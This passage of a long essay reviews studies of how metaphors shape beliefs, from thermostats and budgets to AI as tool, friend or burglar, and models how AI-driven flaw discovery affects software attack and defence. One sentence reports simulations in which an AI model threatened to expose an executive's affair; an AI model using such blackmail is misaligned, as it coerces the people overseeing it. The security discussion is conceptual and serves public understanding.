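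Many people think a thermostat works like a valve, so that a higher setting heats the house faster. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed 12 people in Michigan and found two who held this valve theory fully and at least three who held part of it. He also cites a survey of 38 Welsh homes in which 62 percent of residents said that turning the thermostat up full would heat the house to the desired level sooner. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, between 24 and 46 percent would have set the dial too high, depending on which similar situations the researchers had asked about first. Kempton estimates from these figures that 25 to 50 percent of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

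None of this proves that the comparison causes the mistake, since people who already misunderstand thermostats may naturally compare them to valves. The best hint of a causal effect is that the students' answers varied with the earlier questions.

The valve theory also gives some right answers. It correctly implies that turning the heating down at night saves fuel. One woman told Kempton that her husband disagreed, because he thought reheating the house in the morning would use more than they had saved. He was reasoning from the more accurate theory, in which the thermostat is a switch, but he had overlooked that a cooler house loses less heat. Kempton warns that converting everyone to the switch theory could waste far more energy than it saved if people stopped turning the heating down at night. The harm a metaphor does depends on which questions people use it to answer, not only on how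 badly it describes the mechanism.

### Would several analogies be better than one?

Medical students make similar mistakes about the body. *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) describes eight ways a single analogy can mislead students. One example is the comparison of blood vessels to household plumbing. Plumbing has rigid pipes and steady pressure, so only resistance holds back the flow, which depends mainly on the width of the pipe. But blood vessels stretch, and the heart has to accelerate the blood with every beat, and both facts affect how hard the blood is to move. Students often left these effects out or treated them as forms of resistance, for instance by assuming that stretchiness matters only because a stretched vessel is wider.

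None of these students thought that blood vessels were rigid, but they still accepted conclusions that depended on the false comparison. A survey that asked only whether AI is literally like a burglar or a brain could miss such errors.

Students also compared a failing heart to an overstretched balloon and concluded that the heart fails because it has stretched too far, when it actually enlarges in response to failing. According to Spiro and colleagues, such misconceptions survived even when teachers and textbooks had stressed the limits of an analogy.

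They propose adding another analogy wherever the first one fails. Teachers often compare a muscle fibre to a rowing crew, because tiny arms inside the fibre pull like oars. But oars slip through water, whereas the arms attach to something and drag it inwards. A turnbuckle, the threaded fitting that draws two rods together, illustrates this inward pull better. A woven finger trap shows why the fibre can stretch only so far. Rowers also pull in unison, which the arms do not, so students imagine a ship on which someone calls out the numbers of the rowers who should pull. Students then use each analogy for the questions it helps them answer well.

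This is a sensible idea, and it worked for one person, who solved the resistor problem by switching from water to a crowd. But Spiro and colleagues had only informal evidence that their method helped, as they had not finished formal tests when they wrote. They also don't say how many students made each mistake. Their paper is good evidence that these errors occur, but weak evidence of how common they are or how to correct them.

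### Fighting cancer

Public health lies somewhere between circuits and politics, since some of its questions have right answers but people also feel strongly about them. People fight an enemy by attacking it, but they reduce their risk of cancer partly by holding back, for example by drinking less. In *The war on prevention* (2015), Hauser and Schwarz therefore predicted that describing cancer as an enemy would weaken people's intentions to limit themselves.

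The experiments supported the prediction. Hauser told Cancer Today that changing five key words in a paragraph, with phrases such as "enemy uprising", was enough to weaken people's intentions to avoid things like red meat and alcohol. He also called the studies small, and no direct replication appears to have been published. Research on flu offers some indirect support. Comparing the virus to a beast or an army made people more willing to get vaccinated, which is much more like fighting than eating less red meat is.

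*The War on Prevention II* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2020) reports four further experiments in which Americans recruited online read about a cancer patient. Some versions described the patient as fighting a battle, while others described a journey or used no metaphor. Readers of the battle versions rated the treatment as harder in all four experiments, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. The pooled effect was d = 0.23. We can't call the higher ratings errors, because the experiments had no independent measure of how hard the treatment would be.

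In one of the experiments, which came closer to testing a question with a right answer, people rated their agreement with fatalistic statements, such as that a person destined to have cancer will develop it however they behave. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement averaged 2.53 among those who had read about a battle and 2.24 among those who had read about a journey, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. If we treat fatalism as false, since behaviour does affect the risk of cancer, the battle group was further from the truth, although both groups leaned towards disagreeing. But 19 percent of the battle group dropped out before this question, against 11 percent of the journey group, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed. The experiment also had no version without a metaphor, so we can't tell whether the battle made people more fatalistic or the journey made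 them less so.

Another failed prediction was that the battle metaphor would make people quicker to see a doctor about a worrying symptom. Hauser and Schwarz expected this because soldiers watch for the enemy. By the stricter of two measures, 33 percent of the battle group and 30 percent of the journey group would have put off seeing a doctor, which is no real difference. War suggests difficulty, surrender and vigilance, among other things, and researchers can't yet predict which of these people will apply to cancer. Listing the mismatches between a metaphor and its subject therefore shows which errors are possible, but is much less reliable for predicting which ones people will make.

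### The household budget

Politicians often say that a government, like a family, must live within its means. The comparison has a clear mismatch. A family that spends £100 less on groceries doesn't usually lose any wages as a result, but a government's spending is part of the income it taxes. Suppose it cuts spending by £10 billion, national income falls by the same amount, and it collects 35p in tax on each pound of income. It loses £3.5 billion in revenue, so the deficit shrinks by only £6.5 billion. Someone who reasoned from a family budget would expect the full £10 billion. (Economists disagree about how far income falls in practice, and it depends on the state of the economy.)

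Barnes and Hicks (2022), in *Are Policy Analogies Persuasive?*, studied the analogy between government and household budgets because theory made it a "most likely case" for a metaphor to shape political opinion through people's reasoning. Using British surveys, they found no evidence that the analogy caused people to favour cuts. People who already favoured cuts seem to have endorsed the analogy to justify their view. The study measured preferences, so its result doesn't rule out that the analogy gives people false beliefs about deficits. But it does count against the common explanation that voters accepted austerity because they thought of the government as a household.

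The comparison may still affect what voters consider relevant. In an experiment in *Metaphorical Accounting*, people read the same information about the American federal budget, but the text described the budget as either similar to or different from a household's. Those who read that it was similar gave more weight to a presidential candidate's personal finances than the other group did. The experiment had no independent measure of how much weight those finances deserved.

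People can also see what a metaphor implies without being persuaded by it. In *Extended Metaphors are Very Persuasive*, Thibodeau, Berretta and Iyiewuare asked 99 people to match pairs of metaphors to pairs of responses on ten issues, including crime, education and housing. About 81 percent of the matches were as expected. Another 988 people read about the same issues and gave their own answers. They chose the response that fitted the metaphor 51.3 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected if the metaphor had no effect. The figure rose to 54.9 percent when the responses repeated the metaphor, for example by using the word "treat" when the problem was described as a virus.

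A student facing an unfamiliar circuit may have nothing to reason with except a comparison to water or a crowd. Voters usually have a party, some experience and other arguments to draw on, so we should expect a metaphor to influence their answers less. By the same reasoning, the risk of error should be greatest when a policy question depends on a technical fact that most people don't know and can guess only from a single comparison.

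## Do the metaphors and wording used for AI change what people expect of it?

Few people know how an AI system works, but most can compare it to something. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans a month for the best metaphor for how AI works and why they chose it. They collected more than 12,000 responses over twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, and nearly 11,800 of the metaphors were usable.

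Software sorted most of the answers into 50 groups by meaning, and the researchers merged these into 20 common metaphors. "Tool" and "brain" were the most common, at 10 percent each, followed by "search engine" at 9 percent and "assistant" and "robot" at 8 percent each. Genies and other mystical beings made up 4 percent and gods 1 percent, and only 57 people called AI a thief.

### Scoring the metaphors

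To score an answer for human-likeness, Cheng and colleagues had a language model estimate how well "he" or "she" would fit in place of "AI", compared with "it":

human-likeness = log (probability of "he" or "she" ÷ probability of "it")

"He is a teacher" is a much more likely sentence than "It is a teacher", so "AI is a teacher" scores above zero and counts as human-like.

To measure warmth and competence, the researchers used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. They did the same with 6,180 words that earlier work had linked to high or low warmth and competence, then placed each answer on a scale from cold to warm and another from incompetent to competent. "A wise old friend" came out as warm and competent, and "shoddy thief" as neither. Most answers scored positive on both scales.

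These scores measure the associations of words, which may differ from what a person meant. For example, an answer that compared AI to a dog that is gentle and loving but liable to bite without warning counted as warm.

Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent and average warmth by 41 percent. "Teacher", "friend" and "assistant" became more common, while "computer" and "search engine" became less common. Different people answered each month, and chatbots changed in that time. We therefore can't tell from the trend whether people picked up a new way of talking about AI or noticed that chatbots had become more pleasant to talk to.

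### Metaphors and trust

The same people also said how far they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. Their age, sex, race and use of AI, along with the month of the survey, accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors accounted for another 3 percent, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness another 6 percent, for a total of 21 percent. All these factors together accounted for 18 percent of the variation in willingness to use AI. People tended to trust AI more if they gave warm and competent metaphors or called it a brain or a god, and less if they called it a thief.

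Calling AI a friend may make people trust it, but trusting a chatbot could also lead people to call it a friend. A third factor could also produce both. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025), in *Artists or art thieves?*, found that Americans who followed technology news or watched science fiction were more likely to support AI art. Those habits could easily supply people with metaphors too.

The metaphors people gave also often expressed the attitude they were supposed to predict. One participant compared AI to a thief, saying that it passes off other people's work as original and that its makers created it to steal jobs. That is already an opinion about AI, so it is no surprise that such people don't trust it. Cheng and colleagues count seeming trustworthy as part of warmth, so the link between warmth and trust is partly a link between two measures of the same thing. And because everyone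 gave a metaphor before answering the questions about trust, the first answer may have influenced the later ones.

Women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors for AI than men did, yet women trusted AI less. This is hard to square with a simple theory that human-like metaphors create trust. Their metaphors also portrayed AI as less warm and less competent, which may affect trust more than human-likeness does.

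Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show causation. They still advise designers to be careful with figurative language, and they suggest that "tool" may be more accurate than "genie" or "god". That may be good advice, but the survey did not test it or measure whether anyone trusted AI more than it deserved.

### Human-like and plain descriptions of products

Experiments with random assignment can establish the direction of influence. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) wrote short pitches for eight pairs of invented products, such as two drones or two medical apps. They randomly gave one product in each pair a human-like description and the other a plain one. The human-like pitches used words for thinking ("believe"), independent action ("choose"), biology ("neurons") and conversation ("tell"). The 954 participants then picked the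 product they would be more likely to trust for their own use, the one they thought would give its users better results, or both in turn.

On the question of personal trust, participants chose the human-like version 2,544 times and the plain version 2,441 times, or 51 percent against 49. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. One of the researchers was Emily Bender, a critic of the name "artificial intelligence", so the result is unlikely to reflect a wish to defend human-like language.

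Results differed somewhat between products. People picked the human-like version about 56 percent of the time for personal assistants and for recommendation systems, which choose what a shop or a video site shows next. Both results remain significant after a correction for testing eight pairs. When people were asked which product would give better results, only recommendation systems showed a difference, and it was weaker.

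The two products in each pair did different things, and many participants seem to have chosen based on what was at stake. One said they would trust AI to transport goods sooner than to transport people. Others distrusted both products and picked the one they distrusted less. This forced choice shows which product people prefer, but it can't show whether human-like wording makes them trust AI more in general.

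### A longer text and a wider set of questions

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people much more to read and asked about more than trust. Each participant read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles about either large language models or recommendation systems. The researchers had edited the articles into a human-like and a neutral version. For example, in the human-like version of one passage, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the neutral version nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Other edits described people using AI to produce content instead of AI crafting it.

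Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers analyzed only those who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right. That left 366 readers of the human-like versions and 352 of the neutral ones. Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI instead, so the researchers could check whether a single reading session could change anyone's mind.

The results are *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 8 in favour of no effect means the results are eight times as probable if the wording makes no difference as they are if it makes a difference of roughly the size the researchers had in mind. By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence and one above 10 is strong.

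| Topic | Human-like against neutral wording | Before and after the danger articles |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible when AI does harm | No effect (6.4 to 7.3) | No change for users (4.8) or developers (3.3), unclear for the AI system |
| Whether humans could lose control of AI | No effect (7.1) | Unclear |
| Whether AI will replace human workers | No effect (9.2) | No change (7.0) |
| How far testing can make AI safe | No effect (8.0) | Less confidence (37) |
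| Whether AI is good or bad for society | No effect (8.2) | More negative (147,324) |

Responsibility was measured separately for the user, the developer and the AI system. The figure for workers combines six questions, and the evidence was inconclusive (1.8) on one of them, whether AI will match human teachers within 10 to 20 years. Among people who had read about language models, there was a weak sign that human-like wording raised expectations on that question. With thirteen measures, we should expect about one such weak result by chance.

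In the raw averages, opinion on the five-point question about society became slightly more favourable after either version, and the wording changed the size of that shift by only about 0.03 points. By contrast, opinion fell by 0.40 points after the danger articles.

The danger articles probably also made people more worried about losing control, although the table lists that result as unclear. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, and the later questions described more extreme possibilities, such as humans no longer being able to turn AI off. Agreement therefore dropped in every group, but by only 0.14 points among people who had read about dangers, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other four groups. Comparing the groups directly would have been a better test here than comparing one group's answers before and after.

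### How small an effect could this experiment detect?

The strength of the evidence for "no effect" depends on the size of effect the researchers assumed. Hou and colleagues assumed that any effect of the wording would typically be about half a point on a five-point scale. If the true effect were a few hundredths of a point, the Bayes factor would usually still favour "no effect", because an effect that small is much closer to zero than to half a point. When the researchers halved the assumed size, the factor for language models and society fell from 6.6 to 3.4.

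A more familiar way to put this is to ask what size of Cohen's d the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting at the usual 5 percent threshold. For a simple comparison of two groups, the answer is

d ≈ 2.8 × √(1/366 + 1/352) ≈ 0.21

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5 percent threshold, and 0.84, which comes from the 80 percent chance. Turning the formula round shows why an experiment needs nearly 10,000 people per group to detect a d of 0.04, the average for word-level metaphors in the 2019 meta-analysis:

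people per group ≈ 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.04)² = 9,800

An experiment with 366 and 352 people would miss an effect of that size more than nine times out of ten.

Measuring opinions twice improves these odds because it removes much of the difference between people who liked AI to begin with and people who did not. If r is the correlation between people's first and second answers, subtracting one from the other multiplies the variance by 2(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.8, the variance is multiplied by 0.4, which lowers the smallest reliably detectable d from 0.21 to about 0.13 and the number of people needed to detect a d of 0.04 from 9,800 to about 3,900 per group. With a correlation of 0.5, there is no gain. The question about society was the same both times, so the gain there was probably large. The questions about responsibility, control and testing changed between the two surveys, which would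 have lowered the correlation.

The experiment can't rule out the tiny effect that changing a few words usually has, but it is evidence against a larger one. In the same meta-analysis, word-level metaphors had an average effect of 0.27 on beliefs, and even a simple comparison with this many people would detect an effect of that size about 95 percent of the time. Several of the experiment's questions were about beliefs, including whether humans could lose control of AI and what testing can prevent. Either human-like wording affects beliefs less than political metaphors do, or the earlier estimate was too high.

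### Stronger messages

The danger articles changed opinions, but they differed from the others in much more than their wording. One was part of a research paper on catastrophic risks, another reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had left Google to warn about the technology, and a third described simulations in which an AI model threatened to expose an executive's affair. The articles also used metaphors, such as a ticking clock and a comparison with nuclear weapons. But readers who had never heard of the blackmail experiment may have thought worse of AI simply because they learned about it.

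The same is true of most experiments that have changed people's views of AI. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes an American survey in which people read a single sentence for or against AI. The favourable "social progress" sentence mentioned safer and better lives, while the unfavourable "Pandora's box" sentence warned of dangers, disruption and the possible end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 59 percent among people who read the first, 55 percent among those who read the second and 58 percent among those who read neither.

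The researchers called the message "Pandora's box", but the sentence people read mentioned neither Pandora nor a box, so the four-point gap is evidence about the effect of a short warning rather than the myth. Some respondents also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films. The pictures had no effect by themselves, but they changed how people responded to the sentences. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that pictures of robots distort the public debate.

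Longer messages have had larger effects. In May 2024, researchers gave about 1,700 Americans one of two mock news articles of just over 400 words, while 1,330 others read only a definition of AI. Both articles covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. On education, one article said AI would tailor lessons to each student, while the other said students might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers.

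| Opinion, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effects on jobs, health, safety, education and quality of life will be positive | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

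The figures show the difference from the group that read only the definition. The paper gives the same two numbers for support and for whether the benefits outweigh the risks, so one pair may be a copying error. The article on risks changed opinion at least about twice as much as the one on benefits. As in the research on political metaphors, beliefs about what AI will do changed more than opinions on policy. Reading about the benefits made people more hopeful but did not reduce their support for regulation.

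The survey dropped people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but it had no such test for those who saw only the definition. The people left in the article groups may therefore have been more attentive, or more interested in AI, than the comparison group, which may have affected the size of these shifts.

### Two experiments in Germany

Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, varied the message and the wording separately, so we can see how the two combine. In their first experiment, 862 Germans read a news article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version stressed progress and the other risk. Within each version, the article described the chatbot in human-like terms (warm, empathetic), machine-like terms (precise, objective) or neither.

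The version that stressed risk and contained no such description produced the least trust. The table gives the difference from that version on a seven-point scale, for a person with average experience of AI and average attitudes to it:

| | No description | Human-like | Machine-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article stressing risk | 0 | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Article stressing progress | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

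Silva Luna and colleagues conclude that stressing progress and using machine-like wording both increased trust, but their table suggests that each effect depended on the rest of the article. Stressing progress raised trust by 0.43 points when the article did not describe the chatbot's character and had almost no effect when it did. Machine-like wording raised trust by 0.48 points in the article about risk and not at all in the article about progress. Any one reassuring element seems to have been enough, and a second added nothing. The largest differences are about a third of a standard deviation, but they all depend on one group's low score, and each of the six groups had only about 144 people.

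The machine-like description did at least as well as the human-like one, which critics of human-like language might not expect. But "precise" and "objective" are compliments, and they are relevant to a chatbot that gives medical information. A reader who trusts a system more after hearing that it is precise is responding to a claim about its quality, which could be true or false.

In the second experiment, 868 people first read an article on AI and labour shortages that stressed either progress or risk. They then talked to a chatbot about devices that connect brains to computers. Half used a version called Kai, which had a human face and wrote warmly. The others used a version called InfoBot, which had a picture of a chip and kept to the facts. People felt a stronger personal connection with Kai. Among those who had read about risk, the difference was 0.54 points on a seven-point scale. But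 people did not rate Kai significantly higher on trust, usefulness or willingness to use it again. The article had no direct effect on any of these ratings.

Silva Luna and colleagues did find an indirect effect of about 0.05 points, in which the progress article reduced fear and lower fear was associated with higher trust. The study randomized which article people read but not how afraid they felt, so even this small effect may partly reflect other differences between fearful and unafraid people.

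Inattentive participants probably weakened both German experiments. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer throughout more than one block of questions. That rule would have removed about three-quarters of the sample, so before looking at the results they relaxed it to five blocks or more. Careless answers make real effects harder to find, so the many results close to zero are weaker evidence that there was no effect.

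### Separating metaphor from information and tone

Suppose a newspaper calls an AI system a burglar, and its readers become more worried. The word might have led them to reason about AI as they would about burglars. They might instead have learned from the article that the system can break into computers. Or they might have noticed that the writer disapproves of AI and taken that as a sign that something is wrong. Only the first of these is an effect of the comparison itself. Learning that the system can break into computers may well leave readers better informed.

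To isolate the effect of wording, an experiment has to change the words while keeping the facts and the degree of approval the same. Hou and colleagues came closest to this. They started from neutral articles, tried to preserve the meaning of each passage, and found almost no effect. The experiment with the two mock articles changed the facts and the tone together, and it produced the largest shifts. This pattern suggests that the information in a text about AI matters more than whether the text describes AI in human terms. Messages about an arms race also combine wording with information whenever they include information about a rival.

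A writer who chooses a word also chooses its tone, as with "beast" in the crime experiments. An experiment that removes tone could underestimate the effect of metaphors as people actually use them, but it would still be wrong to credit the word with the effect of a whole article.

Human-like verbs are also a mild kind of metaphor. People have said for decades that computers "know" or "remember" things, and many readers may no longer notice the comparison. Calling AI a burglar or a genie is more striking, so the results for "think" and "decide" may not apply to such metaphors. Fewer experiments have tested vivid metaphors for AI, though FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) considered metaphors among its candidate framings.

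None of these experiments scored people's answers against the facts, so they can't show that anyone was misled. They show only which texts raised or lowered people's expectations. Some of the answers can eventually be checked, such as the prediction that AI would be as good as human doctors within 10 to 20 years.

### What repeated exposure could add

Hou and colleagues point out that small effects might accumulate, since people meet human-like descriptions of AI again and again. How much they could accumulate depends on how quickly each effect fades. Suppose that every exposure shifts opinion by 0.04 standard deviations, and that a fraction k of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. After many exposures, the total approaches

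0.04 ÷ (1 − k)

If half the effect survives each time, the total never exceeds 0.08, which is still tiny. If 90 percent survives, the total approaches 0.4, which would be large enough to matter. This model assumes that the tenth exposure works as well as the first and that people hear nothing to the contrary. Both assumptions are generous, but the calculation shows why we can't judge the effect of repeated exposure from a single session. We would also need to know how long the effect lasts, and participants in these experiments answered the questions in the same session as the exposure.

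Past exposure to human-like descriptions of AI also complicates the comparison. About 89 percent of the participants in Hou and colleagues' experiment had used a chatbot, and presumably all of them had come across such descriptions before. Even the neutral articles contained ordinary terms such as "deep learning" and "AI". The experiment therefore measured the effect of additional human-like language on people who had already seen a lot of it. If that language had shaped their views years earlier, removing it from eight pages would change very little.

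Hou and colleagues tested whether reading human-like descriptions of AI leads people to write them, since the effect could then build up as each reader passed the habit on. Before and after reading the articles, participants described a picture of someone talking to a chatbot, and a language model counted the human-like phrases. People who read the human-like articles did not clearly use more of these phrases than people who read the neutral ones, although the evidence was weak (a Bayes factor of 2.9 in favour of no difference). People who read about the dangers of AI did use more. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor they report, 2.67, is below their own threshold of 3.

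Cheng and colleagues recorded a rise in human-like metaphors for AI. The wording people encounter could have slowly changed how they see AI, or people could have been describing more capable chatbots, and the rise fits both explanations equally well. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see different wording for weeks or months while the systems they use stay the same.

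## What do the burglar and the inspector get right and wrong about attack and defence?

Software security is a good place to look for misleading metaphors, because many conclusions about it are plainly true or false. AI models can now search programs for flaws that would let an intruder in. Some people compare such a model to a burglar who tries every window in the street, and others to an inspector who checks the same houses and tells the owners what to repair. Both comparisons are partly right, because finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders. But the two comparisons suggest different answers to practical questions, such as who is in danger from a flaw and whether better AI will make software safer.

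To judge whether those answers are right, we need to know the steps that lead from a flaw to an attack or a fix, and which of them AI has sped up.

### From a flaw to an attack or a fix

Most flaws begin as programmers' mistakes, and some sit in widely used software for decades before anyone notices. An attacker who finds one can write an exploit and run it against systems that use the software. If a defender finds one, someone has to check that it is real and report it to the *maintainers*, the people who look after the program. They write, test and release a patch, which everyone who uses the program then has to install. Until they do, their copies are still vulnerable, and attackers can get a good idea of where the flaw is from the patch.

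AI has clearly sped up the discovery of software flaws. According to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that the bodies that register flaws had added more than 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, the American security company that made the count, says researchers found most of them with AI's help. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, forecasters had expected about 66,000 for the whole year. Part of the rise, however, came from two large cataloguers, one of them VulnCheck, adding old flaws to their records.

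Checking and fixing flaws has not kept up with finding them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws with its own models, but its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in early November Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but that had no fix on record. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that in the eight weeks to 2 November, Anthropic's total findings rose by 11,813 and its fixes by 15.

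The figure of 217 understates what AI has done for defenders. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects, so it leaves out any that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners found and patched in their own products. VulnCheck itself credits Anthropic with 442 published flaws. Help Net Security reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws for a single Firefox release after searching the browser with Anthropic's models. A company that controls both a program and its updates can evidently fix flaws much faster than a volunteer with a backlog of reports.

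Attackers have become faster too. The median time between the publication of a flaw and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck in KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). (A CVE is a numbered entry in the public register of flaws.) An adviser at another security firm, Recorded Future, put the average time to exploit a flaw at 72 hours in 2025 and 24 hours in 2026 (Carrier Management, 2026). Figures this far apart must rest on different definitions, but both fell sharply. Neither shows how much of the change AI caused. In July a VulnCheck researcher judged that AI had so far helped people who look for flaws more than it had helped people who exploit them, according to Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026).

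### How many flaws do attackers use?

Attackers use only a small fraction of the flaws on record. KIberblick reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws by 13 November and had 1,363 entries for the year in its catalogue of exploited ones, or about 1.4 percent. Someone who pictured a burglar using every new flaw would overestimate the number exploited by a factor of more than seventy.

The percentage of flaws that attackers exploit has held roughly steady, but the total number of flaws has doubled, so attackers are exploiting about twice as many. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August, against 127 in the whole of 2025, which is a monthly rate about two-thirds higher.

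Another reason not to rely on the 1.4 percent is that more organisations are now allowed to register flaws, so the number of published flaws has grown for reasons unrelated to attacks. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, shows published and exploited flaws side by side but deliberately does not divide one by the other. It counts 674 exploited flaws for the first eight months of 2026, nearly five times Google's figure for the same months. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* gives 422 exploited flaws for 2025, more than three times Google's figure for that year, although its source was VulnCheck.

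The counts are still consistent enough to judge people's beliefs against. The claim that attackers exploit most recorded flaws is false by every count, and the claim that they exploit about one in a hundred is close enough. A survey couldn't fairly ask people to choose between 1 and 1.5 percent, because the answer depends on the catalogue.

### A toy model of attack and defence

Whether better AI makes software safer is harder to determine, because the answer depends partly on future events. A simple mathematical model shows which factors matter. Suppose a collection of software contains N flaws. Attackers and defenders search independently with equally good tools, and each group finds a share f of the flaws. Defenders then get fixes installed for a share p of the flaws they find.

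Attackers begin with N × f flaws. Because the two searches are independent, defenders have found a share f of those as well, and they have fixed a share p of what they found. A share f × p of the attackers' flaws therefore no longer works, which leaves

flaws attackers can still use = N × f × (1 − f × p)

With 1,000 flaws, the results look like this:

| Share each side finds (f) | All fixes installed (p = 1) | 80% installed (p = 0.8) | Half installed (p = 0.5) |
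|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 300 | 375 |
| 0.75 | 188 | 300 | 469 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 206 | 500 |
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 500 |

Suppose there are a thousand flaws, attackers and defenders search for them independently, and defenders fix every flaw they find. If each side finds 1 percent, attackers are left with about ten flaws, because the two sides seldom find the same one. If each side finds half, attackers are left with about 250. If each side finds 99 percent, attackers are again left with about ten, because defenders have fixed almost everything the attackers found.

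So equal improvements on both sides help attackers until f reaches 1 ÷ (2p), and help defenders after that. If defenders install every fix, the turning point is f = 0.5. If they install 80 percent, it is f = 0.625. If they install half or fewer, there is no turning point, and attackers gain from every improvement in searching. For example, at p = 0.5 and f = 1, defenders know about every flaw, but attackers can still use 500 of them.

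### Will defenders gain in the end?

The optimistic argument about AI and security follows the first column of the table. Finding flaws used to take scarce, skilled labour, so people had searched only a little of the world's code, and attackers and defenders rarely found the same flaws. With AI, searching nearly all of it takes far less of that labour. Defenders can also find flaws in new programs before release, so those flaws never reach anyone's computer. The transition is difficult because models find old flaws in software that millions of people already use and may be slow to update.

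The argument assumes that the supply of serious flaws runs down. That will happen if the first capable models have already found most of them. But if each new generation of models finds subtler flaws that the last one missed, f measured against all those flaws may stay in the middle of the table for years, which could delay the turning point indefinitely. Both outcomes seem possible on present evidence.

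Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, also expects defenders to struggle at first but gain in the long run. In Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* he argues that AI will get better at writing secure software as well as at breaking insecure software, and that a flaw Mozilla has fixed will never again be available to attackers. But he thinks that finding and exploiting a flaw is easier than finding and fixing one, and that many systems will never be patched.

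In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Barath Raghavan divide systems by how easy they are to patch and how easy it is to verify their flaws. Phones, browsers and major internet services are easy to patch, but cars, fridges, electrical transformers and old banking systems often are not. The toy model's p therefore varies between systems. Suppose that half of the 1,000 flaws are in browsers, where users install 95 percent of fixes, and half are in appliances, where they install 10 percent. When each side finds a tenth of the flaws, attackers can use about 45 in browsers and 50 in appliances. When each side finds nine-tenths, attackers can use about 65 in browsers and 410 in appliances. Whether AI favours attack or defence may therefore depend on the kind of system.

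The model also assumes that both sides have equally good tools. Anthropic tried to prevent that by giving Mythos only to selected defenders. If attackers find 30 percent of 1,000 flaws, while defenders find 90 percent and fix 80 percent of those, attackers are left with 84 they can use. If attackers also find 90 percent, they are left with 252. A head start therefore helps defenders considerably, but it may not last long. Schneier notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found a generally available OpenAI model to be about as capable as Mythos.

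The calculation also assumes, for simplicity, that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If they use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. If the overlap were complete and defenders fixed everything they found, attackers would have no flaws left to exploit, compared with 250 if the searches were independent and f = 0.5. There is some evidence of overlap. VulnCheck found that the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. Its explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. However, an attacker could also find the flaw during that wait.

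Finally, attackers in the model learn only from their own searches. In reality they also read patches and public reports, so publishing a fix exposes anyone who hasn't installed it. Suppose attackers learn of every flaw the defenders find, and fixes for half of those flaws arrive too late. If each side finds half of 1,000 flaws, attackers can use 250 that only they know about and 250 that defenders have found but not yet fixed. The total is 500, up from 375.

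### What each comparison invites people to conclude

We can now check the two metaphors one entailment at a time.

| Source | Entailment | Does it hold for AI and software flaws? |
|---|---|---|
| Burglar | The intruder uses weaknesses that were already there | Yes |
| Burglar | One break-in affects one house | No, since every copy of a program can have the same flaw |
| Burglar | A better lock protects only the household that fits it | No, since one patch can protect everyone who installs it |
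| Burglar | The intruder means harm | Only when a person directs the AI to do harm |
| Burglar | Catching the intruder ends the danger | No, since the flaw remains for others to find |
| Inspector | The owner hears about the fault | Usually, if somebody still maintains the program |
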